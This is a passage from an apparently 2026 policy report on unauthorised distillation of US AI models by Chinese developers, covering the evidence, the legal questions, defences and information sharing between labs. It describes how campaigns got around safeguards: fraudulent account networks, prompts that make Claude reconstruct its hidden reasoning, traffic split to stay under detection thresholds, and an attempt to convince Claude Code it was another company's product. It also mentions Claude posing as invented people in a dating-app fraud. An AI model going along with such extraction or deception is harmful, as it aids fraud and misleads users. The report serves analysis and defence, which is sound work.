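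Class bans are simple to apply when the customer has a well-known parent company, but much harder when the customer is a small firm with a nominee shareholder or buys through a reseller. For now, Anthropic's ban works best against companies that are honest about who owns them. Anthropic told the Financial Times that the ban was difficult to enforce, and in early July 2026 it began closing some of the routes around it.

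Anthropic could afford the direct cost of its rule. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent. A more serious objection is that the excluded customers can still get a frontier model from OpenAI or Google. The usual answer is a law that binds every lab. CNAS supports the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of access.

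OpenAI instead sells to Chinese-owned companies where it can monitor them. In June 2026 it cut off users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, and told the US government. Supporters of this approach can cite the case as evidence that monitoring works. Critics can reply that the users kept whatever answers they had collected before OpenAI acted, and that a rule like Anthropic's would have prevented them from buying those answers from OpenAI.

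Class bans also treat people as suspects because of where they live or work. Anthropic can fairly reply that its rules concern control over companies, not ethnicity or citizenship. This is less convincing to a Russian in New Zealand who loses an account after showing a passport and gets no explanation. Anthropic could reduce the harm by accepting proof of residence and employment and by telling people which rule they broke.

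Bans may also help Chinese developers by giving them customers. The absence of ChatGPT and similar products spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). When OpenAI announced its 2024 block, Chinese companies quickly offered free usage to developers who switched. But China's own internet controls already kept ChatGPT out, so domestic models would have had most of the home market anyway. The resale trade suggests that many Chinese users still prefer American models, even at the risk of losing an account they have paid for. When these users switch to a transfer station, the lab can still read their prompts but has much more difficulty identifying them.

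## Distillation: copying a model from its answers

Some of the prompts that reach American labs through transfer stations come from rival developers running distillation campaigns. A distillation campaign is the large-scale, unauthorised collection of the answers a lab's model gives, to train a competing model. These developers buy access, often under false names.

### How one model learns from another

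Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. It sends 100,000 broken programs to a stronger model (the teacher) and stores the replies. It runs the repaired programs, throws away the ones that still fail, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

During training, the student reads a broken program and predicts the teacher's reply one token at a time. For each token, the training software calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 50 percent results in a penalty of 0.69, and 90 percent results in 0.11. The software then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for every token in the collection.

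The term comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student model learned the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer, not just the answer it chose. If the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" by giving Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 8 percent, the student also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Paris. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the labs' APIs do not give customers the information this method requires. He prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model wrote.

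Distillation is routine under either name. The image-model company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller ones that anyone can download, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions, according to CNAS. Lambert considers synthetic data arguably the most useful day-to-day method researchers have for improving models, and his institute used it for its Olmo 3 model. A student model can even outperform its teacher. An earlier Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of its success to Anthropic distilling it from Opus.

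### What a campaign collects

A developer trains a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection that includes much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training software rewards successful attempts. A distillation campaign can help at each stage. The table follows CNAS's account, but the requests in it are invented for this report.

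| What the campaign collects | A typical request | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | "Fix this program" | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Reasoning traces | "Write out each step that leads to this answer" | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Data cleaning | "Which of these 50 solutions contain an error?" | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Grading | "Score this attempt against these criteria" | Reinforcement learning |

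Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes for itself before it answers, are valuable because they show a student model how to work through a problem, so many US labs hide them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a way around this, in which DeepSeek gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write down the reasoning behind it. The reconstructed reasoning may differ from how Claude actually reached the response, but a student can still learn from it.

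Grading is useful because success is often hard to measure. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether somebody has moved a large codebase into another programming language without breaking any feature. A developer that lacks such a model can pay to use a rival's. Anthropic says that some campaigns also aim to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, which would make the tasks more useful than the model's answers.

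### The disclosures of February 2026

Three US labs reported evidence of distillation campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in writing that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. It traced most of the hostile activity to China and some to Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning traces, but did not identify who was behind it.

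Anthropic gave the most detail. On February 23 it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic did not say how many accounts each company used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. If that means fewer than a thousand, Moonshot must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

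The three companies sought different things from Claude. DeepSeek collected its reasoning and used it as a grader. DeepSeek also asked for harmless-sounding replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects. Moonshot focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and software tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax focused on coding and tool use. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

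Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence". It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and found that details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the campaign's timing with the company's product plans. Other firms had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. If these descriptions are accurate, employees of the companies took part, and the involvement of senior staff at Moonshot makes a rogue engineer there an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic published only its conclusions and one approximate prompt, not the records outsiders would need to check them. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

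In June, Anthropic wrote to the Senate accusing a fourth company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

### How much data is 16 million exchanges?

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens between them, based on a guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses the same guess for each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Tokens at Lambert's rate |
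|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | 130 to 325 billion |

CNAS compares the estimate with the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. That data came to about 6.4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which multiplied 800,000 examples by an assumed 8,000 tokens each. CNAS concludes that the Claude tokens, even if split among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude".

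An equal split would give each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, so "orders of magnitude" is an exaggeration. The real split was far from equal, and DeepSeek, which made R1, took fewer tokens from Claude than the 6.4 billion used to fine-tune R1. Its true total may be even lower, because replies from a model used as a grader can be only a few words long.

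How large a distillation campaign looks also depends on which stage of training it is compared with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that R1's precursor generated about two trillion tokens of its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion. Even 400 billion tokens is modest next to those figures. Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because a campaign's worked answers are most obviously useful there, but it is only one part of making a model.

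Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model, and suspected that they were the work of a small team that the rest of the company may not have known about. This is plausible, though even a small number of exchanges can improve a model a lot. 150,000 is nearly a fifth of the number of examples used to fine-tune R1, and Epoch AI found that a limited amount of training on reasoning traces is enough to make a competent reasoner. Anthropic's count also includes only the Claude traffic it detected, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI or Google. We therefore can't tell from totals like 16 million how much any one model gained.

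### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation (AA26-251A). The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The table draws on summaries by SecureWorld, Caixin Global and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

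| Company | Its own models | Some of the US models involved | One thing the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | Claude, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 | It got models to write out their hidden reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | It distilled 18 US models |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Claude, GPT-5 | It wanted better customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude Code, Gemini | It tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
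| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude, GPT-5 variants | It spread requests over pools of employees' accounts |
| Z.AI | None identified | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | It took billions of tokens to develop reasoning |

The list includes models from four US developers, so it goes well beyond what Anthropic could have seen on its own. But the agencies also cite MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and "industry disclosures" about networks of tens of thousands of false accounts. Both details match Anthropic's February post, so on these points the advisory adds little independent support for Anthropic's claims.

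Summaries of the allegations about DeepSeek could easily lead readers to think that the original R1 depended on American models that did not yet exist. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its answers cannot have trained the original version of either model. DeepSeek kept updating V3, and later versions could have been trained on GPT-5's answers.

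The agencies also said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of the data that DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. Epoch AI had checked the figure in early 2025, estimated about $5.3 million, and found no sign that DeepSeek was underreporting. Its estimate is compatible with the agencies' criticism because it covered only chip rental. But buying the missing data would not have cost much. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its leading reasoning model at the time, so a collection as large as R1's whole fine-tuning set would have cost about $384,000 at list price. Distillation would mainly have saved DeepSeek the cost of the research that made such answers possible, which the $384,000 doesn't measure.

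### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, claiming world-class results on several benchmarks. Within days Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train the model. Researchers in several countries objected that he had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, though the company had strong commercial reasons to say they had.

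The release dates give the sceptics some support, because they left too little time for Fable 5 to have been the main source of K3's abilities. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3. Anthropic switched it off for all customers from June 12 until about July 1, after the government's order on foreign users. That left Moonshot roughly 18 days to collect answers, and it also had to finish training before K3's release. DeepSeek needed 55 days just to pre-train V3.

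It could still have helped with the last stage. At Lambert's rate, collecting 6.4 billion tokens takes between 256,000 and 640,000 exchanges. Anthropic has described a single reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts, and a network that size would need only 13 to 32 exchanges per account. Fine-tuning on that much text is quick and cheap. In the September advisory, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. That claim is plausible for late fine-tuning, but the agencies have not published evidence that would prove it, such as K3 reproducing unusual mistakes or phrases that appear only in Fable 5's answers.

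China's Ministry of Commerce responded after US officials threatened investigations and sanctions. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The argument fits awkwardly with the denial, because it would be a reasonable defence for a company that admitted to distilling. In April, China's embassy in Washington had called the White House's general accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

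American companies were divided too. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, urging policymakers not to confuse a standard method of building models with unauthorised taking of data. The signatories have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft's cloud offers Chinese ones. By then the administration was effectively drawing a similar line. It treated small or authorised distillation as normal and described industrial-scale distillation through false accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

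### Is it state-backed theft?

The accusation that China is stealing American AI through distillation contains five claims: that Chinese companies trained on American models' answers, that they had no permission to collect those answers, that the answers belong to the labs, that the companies gained a lot from them, and that the Chinese state was behind it. The evidence for these claims ranges from strong to almost absent.

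#### Did the companies train on the answers?

Moonshot and MiniMax, at least, probably trained models on the answers they collected. A lab can see which answers a customer collected, but not what the customer did with them. However, some requests make little sense except as a way to gather training data. Few people need tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, or step-by-step reasoning for answers they already have. MiniMax's campaign also ended with the release of a new model, which Anthropic had expected from the company's published plans.

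Chinese sources also show that distillation is common in China, though they aren't evidence about any particular model. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distil leading models, including without permission. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts".

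#### Did they have permission?

The companies almost certainly did not have Anthropic's permission to distil Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names presumably knows that it would be refused if it used its real name. A few of the accounts at OpenAI and Google may have been genuine, since both sell to some Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, but those sales did not include permission to distil.

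Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. After *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court case on misuse of authorised access, prosecutors would struggle to treat a paying customer's breach of contract as hacking. Using false identities or stolen access keys is more serious. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer. The wrong there is the deception, regardless of what the customer used the account for.

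#### Do the labs own the answers?

The accusation is legally weakest where it treats a model's answers as the lab's intellectual property. US copyright law does not protect text that has no human author, and the labs' terms generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. The answers also don't look much like trade secrets, because a lab sends them to anyone who pays.

Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade-secret protection, because labs try to conceal it and it is valuable partly for that reason. The law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret, so the false accounts would count against the distiller. But it permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, if the product was obtained honestly. A court would have to decide whether a model's abilities can be a secret when millions of people use them every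 day.

LawAI observed in an August 2026 commentary that discussions of distillation often assume that it is a form of theft. Some reporting has added to the confusion. Fortune (2026) wrote that, according to Anthropic, the three companies had "violated corporate law", but the Anthropic passage it quoted mentions only the terms of service and regional restrictions.

The labs' behaviour also suggests doubt about whether existing law covers distillation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The companies have other reasons not to sue, such as defendants being out of reach and the duty to hand over internal documents. But the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that wants Congress to act, also thinks existing laws on hacking and trade secrets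 are probably inadequate. If a model's answers are not trade secrets, collecting them cannot be economic espionage either, no matter who ordered it.

#### How much did it help?

CNAS infers from the companies' behaviour that distillation helps them. They are skilled, well funded and in fierce competition with each other, so if distillation were not helping, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". This is good evidence that the companies expected a benefit, but it doesn't show how large, because even saving a few weeks of work would be worth the price of some false accounts.

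Direct measurements exist only for models whose makers allow distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines small versions of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A student model that is too small cannot learn everything its teacher can do. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

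The amount of computing power saved varied widely with the test. Without distillation, reaching the same score would have required several times more computing power on one set of science questions and at least hundreds of times more on one set of mathematics problems. Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so by this estimate distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Distilled models may also look better on benchmarks than they are in general use.

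Reinforcement learning limits what a lab can copy from a rival's model. In this stage of training, a model has to learn from its own attempts at problems, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. The rival's model can set the problems and grade the attempts, but its answers cannot replace the model's own attempts. Lambert therefore doubts that distillation is crucial to how Chinese labs refine their models. Using another model's answers well also takes skill, because training on them can make a model worse, for reasons researchers often cannot predict.

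Anthropic, which has long campaigned for export controls on chips, goes further. It argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to cite that progress as proof that the controls have failed. Its argument may be right, but its February figures do not establish it, least of all for DeepSeek, whose success started the debate about the controls.

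Distillation probably made some Chinese models meaningfully better at coding and using tools, but nobody outside the companies can say how much better. The evidence doesn't support confident claims that a particular model is mostly stolen or that it owes nothing to its rivals.

#### Did the Chinese state direct it?

Nothing published shows that the Chinese government directed the distillation. The three agencies wrote only that it was likely aware, and SecureWorld notes that they offered this as an inference, without direct evidence. According to CyberScoop's account of the advisory, Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

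CNAS points out that the three campaigns Anthropic described used similar methods although different companies ran them, and suggests that they were "possibly coordinated". A simpler explanation is that the companies may have bought access from the same kind of reseller, whose methods would make the campaigns look alike.

The Chinese state does benefit from distillation. According to CNAS, the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek, and some of the papers in Cheung's review describe distillation for military purposes. This gives US agencies good reason to care about distillation, but it does not show that the state ordered it.

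The remaining, narrower accusation is that Chinese companies used deception to collect answers the labs had forbidden them to collect, and probably trained on them. That is serious enough to justify closing accounts and perhaps some prosecutions for fraud, but it does not establish state espionage.

### The labs' own training data

Authors, artists and news organisations are suing US labs for training on their work without consent. Many people therefore have little sympathy when the same labs complain that others have trained on their models' answers.

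The comparison does not excuse the distillers. Their methods also differ from the labs', since a lab that downloads public web pages has usually not created thousands of fake accounts to do it. But the comparison does weaken the labs' argument about ownership. A lab that calls learning from someone else's text without consent theft would be supporting the authors' case. It is safer for the labs to complain about false accounts and broken contracts, as Anthropic's February post mostly does.

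American developers have also distilled from each other's models. Lambert recalls that US academics and builders of open models used to worry a great deal about the ban on using a model's answers to compete with the lab that made it. The worry faded during 2024, and he knows of no action against any of the smaller builders. Enforcing the ban only against Chinese rivals makes it harder to present as a settled norm that the Chinese companies were the first to break. However, none of the smaller builders ran 20,000 false accounts, and a rule can still be valid when labs enforce it selectively.

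### Making answers harder to copy

The simplest defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Google once showed users Gemini's reasoning traces but quickly stopped, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. The change also affected honest researchers, some of whom had based prominent early work on those traces.

Labs also look for distillation campaigns in their traffic. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and other tools to detect coordinated accounts. It has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types of account that distillers had exploited most. In the September advisory, the agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscribers who use far more than others on the same plan.

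More controversially, the agencies advise labs to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A lab can give a different but correct line of reasoning, change the style, or make the model reason less deeply. Secrecy matters because a distiller who knew that an account was getting worse answers would move to another one.

Honest customers can show the same warning signs. A bank might open an account on a Friday and spend the weekend sorting 200,000 old letters from customers. The account would reach its limit at once, and the prompts would be nearly identical. If the lab silently reduced the model's reasoning, more letters would be sorted wrongly, and the bank would still pay full price. It would have no reason to complain because it would not know that anything had changed. If the lab banned the account instead, the bank would know there was a problem and could appeal.

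The agencies say labs should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to the answers they receive, but a lab can do this only if it knows who they are. An evaluator who wants to test what ordinary customers get may use an ordinary account. If the lab changed that account's answers, the evaluator would publish scores for a worse model than the one on sale. Since the advisory is public, any heavy user who gets a poor answer can now wonder whether the lab made it worse on purpose.

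A careful distiller can also detect secretly degraded answers by sending problems with known solutions through several accounts and comparing the results. Secret degrading is therefore likely to work best against careless distillers and to hurt honest customers who don't check. Changing the style or the line of reasoning does much less harm, because the answers stay correct. A lab could give shallower reasoning only to accounts that an investigator has reviewed.

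The most drastic defence is to stop selling API access to the best models and offer them only inside the lab's own products. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will give up its API soon, because too many customers depend on it. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

### H.R. 8283 and the threat of sanctions

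Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill aimed at distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), on April 15, 2026. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had not become law by July, when the Center for Data Innovation asked for changes so that it would not discourage legitimate research.

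The bill would order an assessment of foreign "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and create a public list of the attackers. It would also authorise sanctions and let the government put the attackers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Congress could create such a list without settling the hardest legal question, which is whether anyone owns a model's answers. But officials could then name a company on evidence that no court has examined, as they did in the advisory.

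The executive branch has taken similar steps. A day after the committee's vote, the White House science office issued its memorandum on distillation, and the State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, in a cable that mentions DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* (2026). The October 2026 sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google did not include any of the six companies in the advisory. They were imposed under an act that covers trade secrets, so applying it to distillers would again raise the question of whether a model's answers are secret.

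CNAS proposes that the president instead use emergency economic powers, in stages. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers involved in documented campaigns and forbid US companies to provide AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers continued, it would freeze their assets too. The threat would matter more to Alibaba, which does business around the world, than to a startup with few foreign customers. It would also have no effect on the models these companies have already released for anyone to download.

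## Threat intelligence: what labs and agencies tell each other

Before the government can sanction a company for distillation, somebody has to show which accounts the company used. The labs can see the accounts but often can't tell who is behind them. An intelligence agency may know, but it normally can't see what those people asked the model without the labs' help.

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure that helps others detect them. The table shows what it usually contains. The examples are invented, including the Shenzhen firm Blue Heron AI.

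| Contents | Example | How long it stays useful | Main risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identifiers | The payment card behind 40 accounts | Days or weeks | The card's owner may be a victim of theft |
| Network addresses | A server that relays requests from Shenzhen | Days or weeks | Innocent customers may use the same server |
| Methods | A prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden reasoning | Until the lab fixes the flaw | A leak would teach other attackers |
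| Attributions | "Blue Heron AI controls these accounts" | Years | It may expose a source or accuse the wrong company |

A lab also has to work out who can act on each piece of intelligence. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of invented people. Anthropic published the studio's web domains and a server address, which anyone could block. It privately gave Apple and Google details of the studio's app-store accounts, and told other AI labs how the studio had used their models. This was a commercial fraud, but a lab could divide information about spies the same way.

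### What labs tell the government

Most of the known sharing is voluntary. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", a phrase that does not identify the authorities or what they receive. Meserole (2026) testified that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. One of these runs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's main point of contact with AI companies. Labs also write to Congress. OpenAI's February letter about DeepSeek, quoted in Defense One (2026), concerned attempts to distil models from "OpenAI and other US frontier labs", so OpenAI was also reporting attacks on its competitors.

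The state laws on safety incidents, by contrast, require labs to report them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes such reporting from information sharing because reports typically go one way, to a regulator, after something has gone wrong.

Investigators can also demand data. Under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law written with email in mind, they generally need a warrant to read the content of messages, but a subpoena is enough to get basic details such as a customer's name and means of payment. The FBI can demand some subscriber records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies compel American communications companies to help monitor foreigners abroad. It expired earlier in 2026, but the surveillance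 can continue until March 2027 under its last court certification, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

The 1986 act also bars the providers it covers from volunteering customer records to a government body, with exceptions for emergencies that threaten somebody's life and for protecting the provider's own rights or property. A lab that catches a spy reading Ukrainian mailboxes can argue that the spy was abusing its service. The argument is weaker if the customer broke no rule but said something an intelligence agency would like to know.

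Labs increasingly have information that an intelligence agency might spend years trying to get. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic received working passwords for a Russian government database, and surveillance data about one person from a user it believes was affiliated with the Chinese army. In its general statement about sharing, Anthropic did not specify whether any US agency received this material.

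Sharing everything would mostly expose people who had done nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What labs tell each other

Labs sometimes warn one another directly, as OpenAI did about the banned user whom Anthropic then traced to a campaign in Kenya. They also have a permanent channel for sharing information in the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on exchanging information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

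Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by February 2026, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum gave no numbers, so it is hard to judge how often members warn each other. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reported that in April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced plans to use the forum against distillation as well. But the labs were still sharing little about distillation that month because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

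xAI was not a member of the forum when CNAS published its paper on distillation in June 2026, though the forum had said it would try sharing information with frontier developers that were not members. CNAS wants commercial routing services to take part as well.

Banks and power companies have long had centres for exchanging warnings about hackers. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed one for AI, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which CNAS still described as a proposal almost a year later. Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, but he may well be right, since the same legal doubts would apply to a new centre.

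Sharing information quickly matters because a distiller can divide its work among several companies. Suppose a campaign sends 90,000 nearly identical prompts a day and each company investigates only above 50,000. If the distiller sends 30,000 each to OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud, none of the companies notices. If they shared what they had seen the same day, they would see the campaign. A report three months later would do little to stop it, since the distiller would have replaced its accounts long before.

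Companies can compare prompts without showing them to each other. Each company uses a hash function to turn suspicious prompts into short fingerprints, which it adds to a shared database. A match shows that two companies received the same prompt. CNAS takes the idea from a forum through which internet companies identify terrorist videos. Prompts are easier to disguise than videos, though, because changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint under an ordinary hash function. The companies would need to hash the parts of a prompt that stay the same throughout a campaign, or use a method that gives similar texts similar fingerprints.

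Some of the most useful warnings are also commercially awkward. Anthropic saw Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, using Claude to grade answers it was collecting from another US lab's best model. Zhipu's staff had given up on Anthropic's Fable model and chosen the other lab's because they thought its safeguards were weaker. The other lab needed to know this, but Anthropic could use it to sell its own model, and a lab that receives such a warning has to admit a weakness to a competitor.

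### The legal limits on sharing

Contracts such as Amazon's privacy promise to its cloud customers are one obstacle to sharing threat intelligence. CNAS says such promises may also restrict how a cloud company uses customer data internally, and that the company's security, safety and sales teams may each hold only part of the evidence.

The Stored Communications Act creates further doubt. CNAS says it is unsettled how the act applies to industry-wide sharing, and wants official guidance that labs may exchange account details, network addresses and hashed prompts. The act protects the content of messages, but it lets a provider give other customer records to anyone except a government body. A lab may therefore find it easier to tell a competitor about a suspicious payment card than to tell the FBI. Hashed prompts are harder to classify, because a hash reveals little by itself but is made from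 the content of a message. Labs must also keep their own privacy promises and obey foreign privacy laws.

Antitrust law makes competitors wary of exchanging information. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might agree that a small company looks like a distiller and all cut it off. That would stop a campaign if they were right, but if the company were an honest startup with a cheaper coding assistant, three powerful suppliers would have jointly shut out a competitor.

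The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed a similar worry in 2014, stating that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is technical and limited, and does not cover sensitive matters like prices. Just Security's article argues that narrow sharing about distillation would probably be lawful too, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down until the agencies say so. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the agencies for a new statement.

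The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the antitrust agencies were already revising their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. A month later, Schnabel and Crane (2026) still argued in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* for a new law to remove the legal doubt.

AI companies have since asked for something more ambitious, an antitrust exemption that would let them agree on limits to AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity. He was not objecting to sharing warnings about hackers, and the labs would benefit from keeping the two requests separate.

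Export-control law may also limit sharing, because under US rules giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if that person works in California. Meserole asked for guidance on what the law allows labs to share, and on when the public could see information that companies voluntarily give the government.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes many of these obstacles for ordinary hacking. It is usually called CISA 2015 but is separate from the agency CISA. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that controls malware, with each other and with the government, even where other laws would forbid it. It also protects them from lawsuits over this sharing and exempts it from antitrust law. Companies must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

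The act is a poor fit for distillation, because a distiller mostly misuses a service it has paid for and may not hack anything. The act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. Information about stolen access keys is more likely to qualify, so the act may cover only part of the evidence from a single campaign.

As of December 8, 2026, the act was due to expire on December 11. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the previous short extension, in September. On December 8, the House introduced another in a bill to fund the government until March 19, 2027. Matishak reports that the act has lapsed a handful of times in two years.

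The Trump administration wants to renew the act for several years, and business groups want ten, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the outgoing chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that a long renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

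Companies may still share information during a lapse, but they lose the act's protections, and their lawyers have to check each exchange against other laws. A system meant for live sharing is much less useful if it has to stop for legal review every few months.
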